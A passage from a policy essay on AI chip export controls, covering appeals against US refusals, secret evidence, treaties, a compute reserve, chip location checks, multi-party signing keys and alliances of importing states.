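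Congress could make a simpler change, without negotiating with anyone, by ending export controls' exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act and sending all appeals to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) recommended both steps in 1991. The exemption dates from 1949, when Congress thought the controls were temporary. ACUS argued that judges could examine many legal and factual questions without interfering in foreign policy, and that the government would still have wide discretion. But Congress kept the exemption when it passed the current export control law in 2018.

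Pagano's *Contrary to National Security* describes what can happen when American judges have this power. In January 2021 the US Defense Department classified Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, as a military company and barred Americans from trading its securities. Xiaomi could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. In March a judge read the department's memo, found "plainly a lack of substantial evidence" and suspended the measure, and Xiaomi came off the department's list of such companies.

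Ordinary review in American courts would make BIS much less dominating. It would not satisfy the working test, because Congress could abolish it again and foreigners would have no say in choosing the judges. But it is probably the largest improvement the United States could make alone.

### Testing secret intelligence

A refusal may rest on an intercepted call or an informant's report that the company never sees. The Court of Justice of the European Union set out a way to handle this in 2013, and a chip panel could adopt most of it:

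- The judges can ask for any evidence, and officials cannot cite secrecy as a reason to keep it from them.
- The judges decide whether officials have good reason to keep the evidence from the person it concerns.
- If there is no good reason and officials still won't disclose it, the judges decide the case without it.
- If there is a good reason, officials can provide a summary, and the judges consider whether the evidence deserves less weight because the person could not answer it fully.

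The summary has to be specific enough for the company to answer. For example, it could state that the company has agreed to pass 600 chips to a buyer in China in March, which might not reveal who supplied the information. A statement that the company "presents a diversion risk" would be too vague.

ACUS suggested showing classified evidence to the applicant's lawyer under a protective order, where security permits. On an internal appeal, a senior official would also have to read the evidence personally and certify that it supported the refusal. Britain uses special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who can challenge secret evidence on someone's behalf but generally can't discuss it with that person after reading it. A special advocate could notice that a report contradicts itself but might miss that it describes the wrong building, which the company would see at once.

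An international panel makes all this harder, since Washington would be reluctant to show intelligence to a judge from another country. The UN Ombudsperson's experience gives some reason for hope. By September 2024 the office had made 22 agreements or arrangements for access to classified information, plus one for a single occasion. A chip panel could similarly leave secret material to one reviewer whom both groups of states trusted. BIS could not use evidence that it refused to show that reviewer. Some smugglers would get chips because the government preferred to protect a source, though BIS could still ask the panel to require inspections for other reasons.

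### While the appeal is pending

Releasing chips to a smuggler is much harder to undo than delaying an honest buyer's chips. BIS can't easily recover hidden chips, whereas an honest buyer who waits a month mostly loses money. Undelivered chips should therefore normally stay where they are during an appeal.

If the Malaysian company could rent out its 2,000 chips for $2 an hour each, a 30-day freeze would cost it up to $2.88 million. If the suspicion has a 5% chance of being true, the freeze is worth this cost, on average, only if a diversion would do more than about $55 million of damage (0.95 × 2.88 ÷ 0.05). If the appeal took a year, the damage would have to exceed about $666 million. A short freeze is therefore much easier to justify. If the supplier state had to compensate buyers for mistaken refusals, officials would also have a reason to check their facts first.

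Chips already in use, by contrast, should usually keep running unless officials can show that someone is about to move them or use them dangerously, because a hospital may need them to read tomorrow's scans. Even then, it may be possible to stop one customer's work without interrupting the hospital's.

Defenders of fast oversight will say that thirty days is far too long if someone is training a dangerous model, and the training could indeed finish before the hearing does. Courts handle similar emergencies through provisional measures, temporary orders meant to stop a situation from getting worse until the judges decide the case. The International Court of Justice can issue them when the claimed rights are plausible and there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm.

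The International Court of Justice can order provisional measures within a day. On 2 March 1999 Germany asked the court to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, and the next day the court ordered the United States to do what it could to prevent the execution. Arizona executed him that same day. In 2001 the court ruled that its provisional measures are legally binding, but a powerful state may still disobey them.

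Chip officials could act even faster, because they would not need the panel's permission first. They could stop a shipment or a training run at once, tell the panel within a day, and keep the order in force for 14 days. It would then expire unless the panel found a plausible danger. Full proof could wait for the main hearing. Under this rule, the US government would have had to justify its order on Anthropic's models by June 26, 2026. ACUS similarly recommended that emergency export orders be followed by a prompt hearing, with a deadline for holding it, and that the restrictions be no wider than the threat.

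The panel might still let an order expire when the danger was real, though requiring only plausible evidence at this stage makes that less likely. Officials could also issue one emergency order after another, so a second order should require new evidence and the panel's approval in advance. For the first 14 days the company would remain at the officials' mercy, but the officials would know they soon had to explain themselves.

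An expiry date is safer than a promise of regular review. The United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries* (2026) reports the removal of an al-Qaida courier listed in March 2012. A drone strike reportedly killed him that October. The committee completed a review of his listing in November 2021 but did not remove him until May 2026. It may have had trouble confirming his death, and sanctions on a dead man can keep his money from his associates. But if listings expired, some government would have had to argue for keeping him on the list.

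### Two appeals from Malaysia

Suppose BIS refuses to let the Malaysian company have its 2,000 chips because an informant says the company plans to smuggle some of them to China. The case starts the same way whether or not the informant is right. The deadlines in this example are only illustrative.

On day 0, BIS sends its refusal to the supplier and the company, alleging that the company has agreed to pass 600 chips to a Chinese buyer through a local trading firm. The chips stay in the supplier's warehouse. The company appeals on day 5, and on day 7 BIS gives its full file to the panel's security-cleared reviewer. On day 10 the reviewer agrees that the informant's name should stay secret, but tells BIS to disclose the trading firm's name if it wants to rely on the allegation, and BIS does so.

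| Day | If the suspicion is false | If the suspicion is true |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | The company shows that the trading firm is a former tenant with the same address | The company denies the agreement and says it will use all 2,000 chips itself |
| 18 | Inspectors find enough power for 2,000 chips, and the company shows them contracts with hospitals and universities | Inspectors find enough power for about 1,400 chips and no plans to add more |
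| 21 | At the hearing, BIS can't connect the company to the trading firm except by the address | The company can't say where the other 600 chips would go, and the informant's account survives questioning by a special advocate |
| 30 | The panel overturns the refusal and publishes its reasons | The panel upholds the refusal and publishes reasons that protect the informant |
| 33 | The licence takes effect automatically and the chips can leave | The chips stay in the warehouse, and the company can't appeal again without new facts |

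The inspection is useful because a data centre's electricity supply is hard to fake. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 2,000 chips need about 2.5 megawatts before cooling. A building with 1.75 megawatts for its servers can run only about 1,400 chips. The shortfall of 600 doesn't prove smuggling, since the company might be keeping spares, but that is a large number to keep in reserve.

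In the first case, the company loses 33 days and up to $3.2 million in rent. Under the present system, it might have lost the whole order because of an old address. In the second case, no chips reach the smuggler, but the company learns that somebody told BIS about the trading firm, and it may work out who. BIS might sometimes drop a good case to avoid exposing a source this way.

A careful smuggler would build enough capacity for all 2,000 chips, which would make him harder to catch. Suppose BIS refuses 100 buyers, of whom 20 are smugglers, and the panel judges 90% of each group correctly. If they all appeal, the panel clears 72 honest buyers and two smugglers. The supplier could limit how many chips are diverted by delivering 500 at a time, with an inspection before each new batch, so that a smuggler who moved the first batch would not get a second.

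### How the procedure could fail

BIS could write that the company "presents an unacceptable risk" without giving specifics. The company could deny this but not disprove it. In Kadi's case, the Court of Justice disregarded reasons that were too vague and made officials prove the rest. Losing cases this way gives officials an incentive to be specific. The burden is not extreme, because they need only one specific, proven reason that is serious enough to justify the decision. Pagano proposes a smaller step for the Entity List, requiring BIS to disclose more of the facts that justify adding a company.

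Delay can amount to refusal. The UN Ombudsperson normally has four months to gather information and two more to discuss it with the petitioner, and each period can be extended by two months. The committee's deadlines follow. A two-year appeal over chips would be worse, because the company might win only after its customers had moved to newer hardware and its bank had withdrawn the loan. Missing a deadline should therefore have consequences. If BIS doesn't produce its evidence on time, the refusal should lapse. If the panel is late, the refusal should stand and a substitute panel should decide within ten days, because the panel's delay shouldn't let a smuggler get chips.

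The forum's rulings might also be only advisory, as the Ombudsperson's reports were before 2011. Binding rulings are not enough on their own, because officials can lose and then refuse again for a different reason. After Kadi's first court victory, the EU took less than three months to adopt a new regulation that kept his assets frozen. BIS should therefore have to give all its reasons in the first refusal, and should be able to refuse again only because of facts it could not reasonably have known then.

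Smugglers might appeal to gain time. Delay doesn't help them if the chips are still in the supplier's warehouse, but thirty days is long enough to remove 600 installed chips by lorry. A company that keeps its chips running during an appeal should therefore have to let inspectors check that they are still there, and should lose permission to run them if it moves any. A smuggler could also set up 20 shell companies to swamp the panel with appeals. To limit this, the panel could hear related appeals together and charge each company a fee, refunded if it wins.

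A fee might stop a biologist in São Paulo from appealing, and a right to appeal is little use to people who don't know about it or can't afford a lawyer. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson received no new petitions between March and September 2024 and thought lack of awareness could be one reason for the low numbers. Petitioners had legal counsel in only 64 of the office's 111 cases. To pass Pettit's eyeball test, people need resources as well as legal protection. The panel should waive the fee for individual researchers and pay for their lawyers.

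## Binding the supplier states

Suppose the review panel orders BIS to let the Malaysian company have its 2,000 chips, and a month later Congress abolishes the panel. Or suppose the panel survives, but BIS never issues the licence. In both cases the company is in a position similar to that of someone with a kind master, because its right of appeal protects it only as long as the United States is willing to accept rulings against itself.

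No constraint on a powerful state is permanent, but a government can undo some in an afternoon, while undoing others would take years and require major sacrifices. Four kinds of constraint are available for chips: domestic law, a treaty, a guaranteed reserve, and rules built into the chips themselves.

### Laws that Congress can repeal

Congress could constrain BIS much more tightly than it does now. A statute could set criteria that leave officials no discretion, let courts check whether officials followed them, and give every export restriction an expiry date. The president could not repeal such a statute alone.

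Congress has recently shown some interest in limiting officials' discretion over chip exports. According to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), a House committee voted 42–2 in January 2026 for a bill that sets two limits on chip performance. Exporters would need a licence for chips above the lower limit and could not sell chips above the higher one to countries of concern. Congress could also block individual licences. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post complaining that the bill "handicaps" President Trump, but the bill would constrain little if it did not limit what the president can do.

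However, limits like these only stop officials from approving sales. A Malaysian hospital needs protection against refusals, such as a law requiring BIS to approve any order for up to 2,000 H100-class chips within 60 days unless it has specific evidence that someone will divert them. Congress could draft such a law just as easily, but few American voters would ask for it.

The hospital's most likely ally in Washington is Nvidia, which wants to sell the chips. Eastland recalls in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in 2025 the company led a successful campaign to keep the Gain AI Act out of the annual defence bill. The act would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. Nvidia had less success the next year, when congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach three chip measures to the next defence bill, including one that would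 keep its Blackwell chips from China for at least 18 months. Nvidia's interests will sometimes match the hospital's, but the hospital can't make Nvidia lobby for it.

Congress could use the same route to abolish foreign buyers' right of appeal. It has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, and a few lines in the next one would be enough. Legislators would risk little politically, since foreign buyers don't vote in American elections.

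Officials can also use emergency powers to get around expiry dates. Congress let the Export Administration Act, an earlier export control law, lapse in August 2001, but presidents kept its controls in force for the next 17 years by declaring a national emergency under a different statute and renewing the declaration each year. An expiry date on chip controls would work only if Congress also barred officials from reissuing the controls under emergency powers.

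### A treaty that takes time to leave

A treaty can give importing states a vote on the rules, which no American statute can secure for them. It might require a majority of the supplier states and a separate majority of the importing states to approve any change, so that neither group could rewrite the rules alone. With four suppliers and 20 importers, a change would need votes from at least three suppliers and 11 importers. However, either group could also block a sensible change.

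Pettit gives an example of how little international law may achieve against a strong state. In April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States in the International Court of Justice for supporting armed rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. Three days earlier, the US government had announced that it no longer accepted the court's authority over Central American disputes, with immediate effect. But in 1946 it had promised to give six months' notice of such a change, and the court held it to that. The United States then stopped taking part in the case. In June 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law and owed Nicaragua compensation.

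The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. The UN General Assembly voted 94 to 3 for compliance, but Nicaragua never received the compensation, and its new government dropped the claim in 1991.

The notice period kept the case going long enough for Nicaragua to win, but enforcement failed because it depended on the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. A chip treaty therefore needs penalties that take effect without a vote. For instance, if BIS ignored a ruling for 60 days, the treaty could allow the other members to stop enforcing the American rule in question. TSMC might still obey Washington because it relies on American equipment, so the strength of this penalty would depend on how well the other members could manage without the United States.

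States may also leave a treaty after losing a case. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled for Mexico in a dispute over Mexican prisoners on American death rows, and the next year the United States withdrew from the agreement that had let Mexico sue. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that the ruling was not enforceable in American courts unless Congress made it so. Congress could make a chip panel's rulings enforceable, but it could later pass another statute overriding them. American judges would apply the newer statute, even though the United States would then be breaking its treaty.

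The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy projects, gives countries less to gain by leaving. It continues to cover existing investments in a country for 20 years after withdrawal. Investors could still bring claims against Italy after it left in 2016.

A similar clause would be easier to accept for chips because they wear out and become obsolete much sooner than a gas pipeline. A supplier state might have to give a year's notice, for example, with buyers then keeping their rights over chips they already owned for another five years. Those rights would last for most of the chips' useful life but would not help anyone get the next generation.

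### A reserve of last resort

Countries with nuclear power stations are similarly dependent, because few states enrich uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tries to reduce this dependence with a reserve of low-enriched uranium, the basic ingredient of reactor fuel, at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Kazakhstan. The IAEA says the 90-tonne stock is typically enough to fill the core of one 1,000-megawatt reactor or refuel it three times.

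A country can buy from the reserve if it meets these criteria:

- exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of fuel to one of its power stations;
- it cannot get the uranium on the market, from another government or by any other means;
- it has a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency, which lets inspectors check that its nuclear material does not go into weapons, and it is complying with that agreement.

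According to the IAEA, its Director General decides whether a request for fuel from the reserve meets criteria the Board of Governors approved in advance, and keeps the Board informed. The buyer pays the current market price, and the agency uses the money to restock, according to Power Technology. The United States, the European Union, Kuwait, Norway and others funded the reserve, but donors do not approve individual sales, so a country that has quarrelled with Washington could still get fuel if it met the criteria.

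A country would not have to give up enriching uranium to buy from the IAEA's uranium reserve. The IAEA states that the reserve does not affect its members' right to develop their own fuel production. An importing state should likewise be able to use a chip reserve without giving up the right to build its own chip industry.

It is hard to tell how well the uranium reserve works. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that, according to the plant operator, nobody had requested any fuel since the reserve opened in 2019. Perhaps suppliers see less point in cutting off a customer who has a backup, or perhaps they would not have cut anyone off anyway. The reserve could help one country through a dispute, but with more than 400 reactors operating worldwide, it is too small to protect everyone from a general embargo.

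The IAEA fuel bank's location in Kazakhstan creates another dependence, because a country trying to get fuel out in a crisis might need permission from one of Kazakhstan's neighbours. The first delivery went by ship from France to Russia and then by train to Kazakhstan, and took four weeks, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium*.

A chip reserve could avoid the transport problem, because people can use its chips from another continent. But chips, unlike uranium, soon become outdated. By December 2026 Nvidia was selling its Vera Rubin chips, two generations after the H200, so a reserve of H200s would already have been out of date for frontier work. If the best chips double in speed every two years, then after four years a reserve that nobody updates will have a quarter of the computing power of an equal number of new chips.

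Such a reserve would therefore do better to run its chips than to store them. Suppose it owned 20,000 H100-class chips and rented them out at $2 an hour under contracts that let it reclaim them at a week's notice. If customers used 70% of the capacity, it would earn about $245 million a year. Replacing a quarter of the chips each year, at an assumed $30,000 each, would cost $150 million, leaving about $95 million for electricity and staff. If a hospital network lost its supplier, the reserve could reclaim chips from its customers and give the network access to them the following week.

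The reserve could operate only if the supplier states first made some concessions. Under the November 2026 rule, a data centre abroad can need an American licence merely for changing its customers. The reserve would therefore need a permanent licence covering every future user who met the criteria, or BIS could block the release that the reserve existed to make. Its chips could not contain an off-switch that a supplier state controlled. The host should be a country that does not export advanced chips, and the director should answer to both supplier and importing states.

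The criteria for using the reserve would be harder to write than those for uranium. A smuggler whom BIS refuses also has a disrupted supply, but the reserve should not help him. One solution is to admit only buyers who have won before the panel and still not received their chips, and existing users who lose their supply for reasons unrelated to their own conduct.

Supplier states could still run down the reserve by refusing to sell it replacements. The reserve would then lose a quarter of its useful stock each year, so importing states might have two or three years to find other suppliers, compared with the 30 days they had for shipments in transit in November 2026.

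### Checking where a chip is

Hardware can restrict buyers, supplier states or both. Location checks mostly restrict buyers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known locations, could send a chip a message and time its reply. Modern AI chips already contain a secret key that proves which chip is answering, so a manufacturer could add the check through a firmware update.

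The method works because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, signals cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip that belongs in Kuala Lumpur answers a server in Singapore within 6 milliseconds, the signal took at most 3 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 600 kilometres of Singapore. It can't be in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away. A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but he can't speed up the reply to make a distant chip look nearby.

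In December 2026 the US Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March, in a version that did not require manufacturers to install location tracking or remote shutdown. Congressional leaders have since agreed to attach it and two other measures to the defence bill.

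The committee's text gives the Commerce Secretary a year to require some mechanism for detecting illegal diversion of exported chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals among the options. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a passage requiring the Secretary to consult three other American departments. It also points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which could give smugglers time to hide the evidence.

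Nvidia acted before Congress did. Its industry association had called mandatory tracking "potentially infeasible", but on 30 November the company announced that many cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. According to Eastland, the software can track processors' locations for US government audits. Customers who have already built their business on Nvidia's chips are in a weak position to object.

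In Pettit's terms, the location check is invigilation, because officials watch the buyer and can cut off its next shipment. An honest buyer may still gain from it. If the Malaysian company could prove every day that its chips had not moved, BIS would have one less reason to refuse the next 2,000. But the company would benefit only if a rule required BIS to accept the proof, and the location check doesn't create one.

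### Seven keys

Another kind of hardware could restrict the supplier states. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, smaller processor. All instructions and data entering or leaving the AI chip pass through this "guarantee processor", which can block anything that breaks its rules. If someone tries to open the case, the device erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip.

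The chip accepts new rules only if enough of the authorized parties have signed them. Each party signs with a private key, and the chip checks the signatures using the matching public keys it stores. The United States could not change the rules on a chip in Malaysia just by passing a law, because it would also need the other parties' signatures.

Suppose seven parties hold keys: three supplier states, three groups of importing states, and the registrar of the review panel. Changing the rules takes five signatures. The supplier states cannot reach five even with the registrar's help, and neither can the importers. Any three parties can block a change, because the other four are not enough.

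If *n* parties hold keys and a change needs *k* signatures, blocking it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few. With seven keys and a threshold of five signatures, for example, two refusals would leave five parties who could still sign.

Whether the power to block protects users depends on what the chips do when nobody signs anything. The same seven parties can produce very different results:

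| Default | Signatures needed | Who can stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips run unless the parties revoke permission | Five to revoke | Any five, by signing |
| Chips stop unless the parties renew permission | Five to renew | Any three, by refusing |
| Chips stop unless the parties renew permission | Three to renew | Any five, by refusing |

Under the first arrangement, the three importing groups can prevent a shutdown by withholding their signatures. Under the second, the three supplier states can cause a shutdown by withholding theirs, without having to persuade anybody or give a reason. Every hospital using the chips would then lose access to them when the current permission ran out.

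A smuggler can defeat the first arrangement by disconnecting his chips from the internet, so that an order to stop never reaches them. Chips that need renewal stop by themselves if they aren't renewed. Petrie and colleagues suggest updates every three months, for example, partly so that every device gets new rules and security fixes.

The third arrangement keeps most of the advantages of the other two. Suppose each party has an independent 10% chance of refusing a renewal. Under the second arrangement, which needs five signatures, renewal would fail 2.6% of the time, or about once in ten years with four renewals a year. Under the third, which needs three, it would fail less than 0.02% of the time. But supplier states that coordinate their export policy do not decide independently, so the second arrangement is riskier than these figures suggest. Coordination makes little difference to the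 third, because three supplier states could block a renewal only if two more parties also refused.

Aarne and Petrie see a danger in making renewal too easy. If all seven parties agreed on stricter rules after discovering a new risk, three of them could secretly renew the old rules for their own data centres, and the chips there could not detect that newer rules existed. Chips could report which version they were running, but a government could claim to have lost some of them. Alternatively, each party's signing device could number its signatures and be designed never to produce two that conflict. The details of such a device still need research.

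Five parties could also sign a rule that slowed the chips used mainly in one of the other two countries. Aarne and Petrie know of no reliable way to make a chip reject unfair rules, and expect powerful states to demand a veto for this reason. They think the simplest workable system would have a small group of approvers, made up of major states and blocs, who must all sign a new rule. Smaller states could share one seat. Giving every approver a veto protects everyone from bad rules, but it lets the approver least worried about AI decide how strict the rules can be.

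A guaranteed minimum of computing that nobody can remove would help users more than any voting rule. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. Even after permission expired, chips could still run in small clusters or run models that the approvers had once declared safe. The hospital could keep reading scans whatever the seven parties did. This feature is technically difficult and might not be available in early versions.

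Other designs give one body the final decision. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes chips that can perform a limited amount of computation before the owner must ask a central authority for a new licence. That authority could be a treaty organisation or a national regulator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to remote shutdown is political, because it creates "a single point of geopolitical leverage". Dividing the keys answers that objection only if importing states hold enough of them.

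### What the chipmaker keeps

Whoever assembles the device installs the public keys. A dishonest manufacturer could install an eighth key, as well as build the secret workarounds and unrestricted chips that Vipra warned about. Importing states would struggle to detect this by inspecting the finished chips.

Aarne and Petrie would therefore put inspectors from rival blocs in the factories and have outsiders test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the tests would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding at least one. For 100 devices the chance would be only about 10%, yet one compromised device may be enough to steal a powerful model.

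Rival blocs could also each supply a guarantee processor for every device, and the device would run only when both processors gave the same answer. A secret instruction from one bloc would then not be enough to get around the rules. But either bloc could build its processor to disagree on command, which would lock the device. Two blocs, instead of one, might then be able to shut down the Malaysian company's devices.

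No arrangement of keys can force a manufacturer to sell newer chips, so a supplier state that cannot turn off a buyer's existing hardware can still withhold replacements until that hardware is outdated. The design also doesn't exist yet. Developing the new hardware would take years, and replacing the hardware already in use would take longer. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, assesses only technical feasibility and does not address sovereignty, although a government asked to install these devices would probably raise that issue first.

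The four constraints differ most in how fast a supplier state could escape them. The table assumes the versions described above.

| Constraint | Who can undo it | How quickly | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the president | Weeks, as part of a larger bill | Low, since foreign buyers cannot vote |
| Treaty | A supplier state that leaves or disobeys | A year to leave, with existing chips covered for five more; a day to disobey | Lost trust, plus whatever the other members do in response |
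| Reserve | Supplier states that refuse to restock it, or the host government | Two or three years for suppliers; a day for the host | Lost sales, and buyers who invest in alternatives |
| Divided keys | The manufacturer, or enough key-holders acting together | One or two chip generations for the manufacturer; up to three months for key-holders | Retaliation by rivals, if they find out |

Congress can pass a statute first, because it needs nobody else's agreement. The treaty and the reserve would add protection against Congress. Divided keys would protect the chips already in use, but a government should not count on them for decisions it has to make in the next few years.

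### Alliances of importing states

Most of the consequences in the table depend on someone being able to impose them. In his 2010 work on international order, Pettit argued that weaker states should form alliances as well as support international institutions. An alliance can give its members enough bargaining power that a strong state cannot treat any of them as it likes.

In *Republican International Relations*, Nathan Wood argues that individuals may be able to enjoy non-domination only if all nations are equally powerful or a global sovereign protects the weak ones. A global sovereign would itself need checks on its power. But Wood describes equality as no nation being able to impose its will on another "without penalty". An alliance might achieve that for chips without matching the United States in anything else.

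China has already used this kind of bargaining power to get the United States to suspend the Affiliates Rule in return for relief from China's rare-earth controls. No lawsuit had come close to achieving as much. But China was bargaining for itself, and its controls could have restricted a Malaysian manufacturer too, so two great powers can check each other and still leave everyone else as exposed as before.

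The same gap appears in Aarne and Petrie's model of an agreement between two rival blocs. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, a bloc gains by breaking the agreement only if its chance of beating its rival exceeds 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%. This gives the United States and China a reason to keep their promises to each other. The model doesn't include Brazil, so neither bloc would lose anything in it by taking away Brazil's vote.

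To change that calculation, importing states need something that supplier states want. Candidates include the land and electricity that American cloud companies need for data centres abroad, Malaysia's factories for testing and packaging chips, Indonesia's mines, which produce much of the world's nickel, and Brazil's large deposits of rare earths.

Suppose cutting off Malaysia would be worth $1 billion a year to Washington, and each of the five countries on the November licence list could cost American companies $300 million a year by holding up permits for new data centres. Malaysia alone could not make the cut-off unprofitable, but an alliance of all five could, by imposing a cost of $1.5 billion a year. If two of them left, the cost would drop to $900 million, too little for the threat to work. Washington would therefore need to offer a good deal to only two of the five.

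The five governments would be what Lovett and Pettit call a capable team only if they agreed on their response before they needed it. So far, importing states have done much less. The Baltic states had no joint penalty to threaten when they complained about the AI Diffusion Rule, and Malaysia answered the November 2026 rule by seeking its own talks with Washington. Malaysia had good reason not to act first, because so much investment was at stake.

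An alliance can also dominate others. If the five countries used their permits to demand chips for surveillance, or shut out a poorer neighbour that wanted to join, they would be abusing the same kind of power they had organised to resist. Pettit's argument supports an alliance that makes supplier states follow shared rules, and the alliance would have to follow those rules too.

### Pax Silica

Some importing states have chosen to join the suppliers instead. In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains, including chips, minerals and energy. India joined in February 2026. *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Coalition To Secure Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Ahmad, 2026) quotes S. Krishnan, a senior Indian official, who wanted India to have a large enough part of the chain that "we cannot be ignored".

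By June the group also included Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the European Union, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, presented the group as an alternative to governing AI through restrictions. He also announced a "Pax Pass", which would speed up members' shipments of AI goods through Panama. In November ten countries, including India and the United States, signed a declaration that describes protecting AI supply chains as a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

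Adding members to a club of supplier states does not necessarily spread power more widely. Advanced chips need American designs, Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory, so a refusal by one country may be enough to cut off a buyer. If each country could supply complete chips, all four would have to refuse. If each of the four had an independent 5% chance of refusing, the chance of at least one refusal would be about 19%. A club that allowed a restriction only when at least three of the four agreed would reduce the chance of a restriction to about 0.05%. A club whose members all followed any one member's restriction would leave it at 19%, and would also close off any way around the refusal.

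The United States has not needed its partners' agreement so far. On 16 November, the day Deccan Chronicle reported the new declaration, BIS released the rule that put Singapore on its licence list. Singapore had been in Pax Silica since at least June, as had the United Arab Emirates and Israel, whose companies the rule also restricts. Membership may have made Washington more willing to listen to these governments, but it did not give them the power to block the rule.

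Supplier states inside the club may not have one either. The third measure attached to the defence bill, the Match Act, would further restrict the chipmaking tools that companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron can sell to China. Eastland reports that American officials would first negotiate with key allies, and that the administration would then have to impose the controls outside the United States. The Dutch and Japanese governments could argue about the terms, but American law would apply to their companies even if they refused to agree.

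Pax Silica would disperse power if its members agreed not to apply their export rules to one another's factories without consent, and if importing states outside the group could appeal against joint restrictions. India and South Korea could reasonably ask for the first commitment, since both have something the United States wants. They have less reason to ask for the right of appeal, because it would protect countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, which were not members in June.
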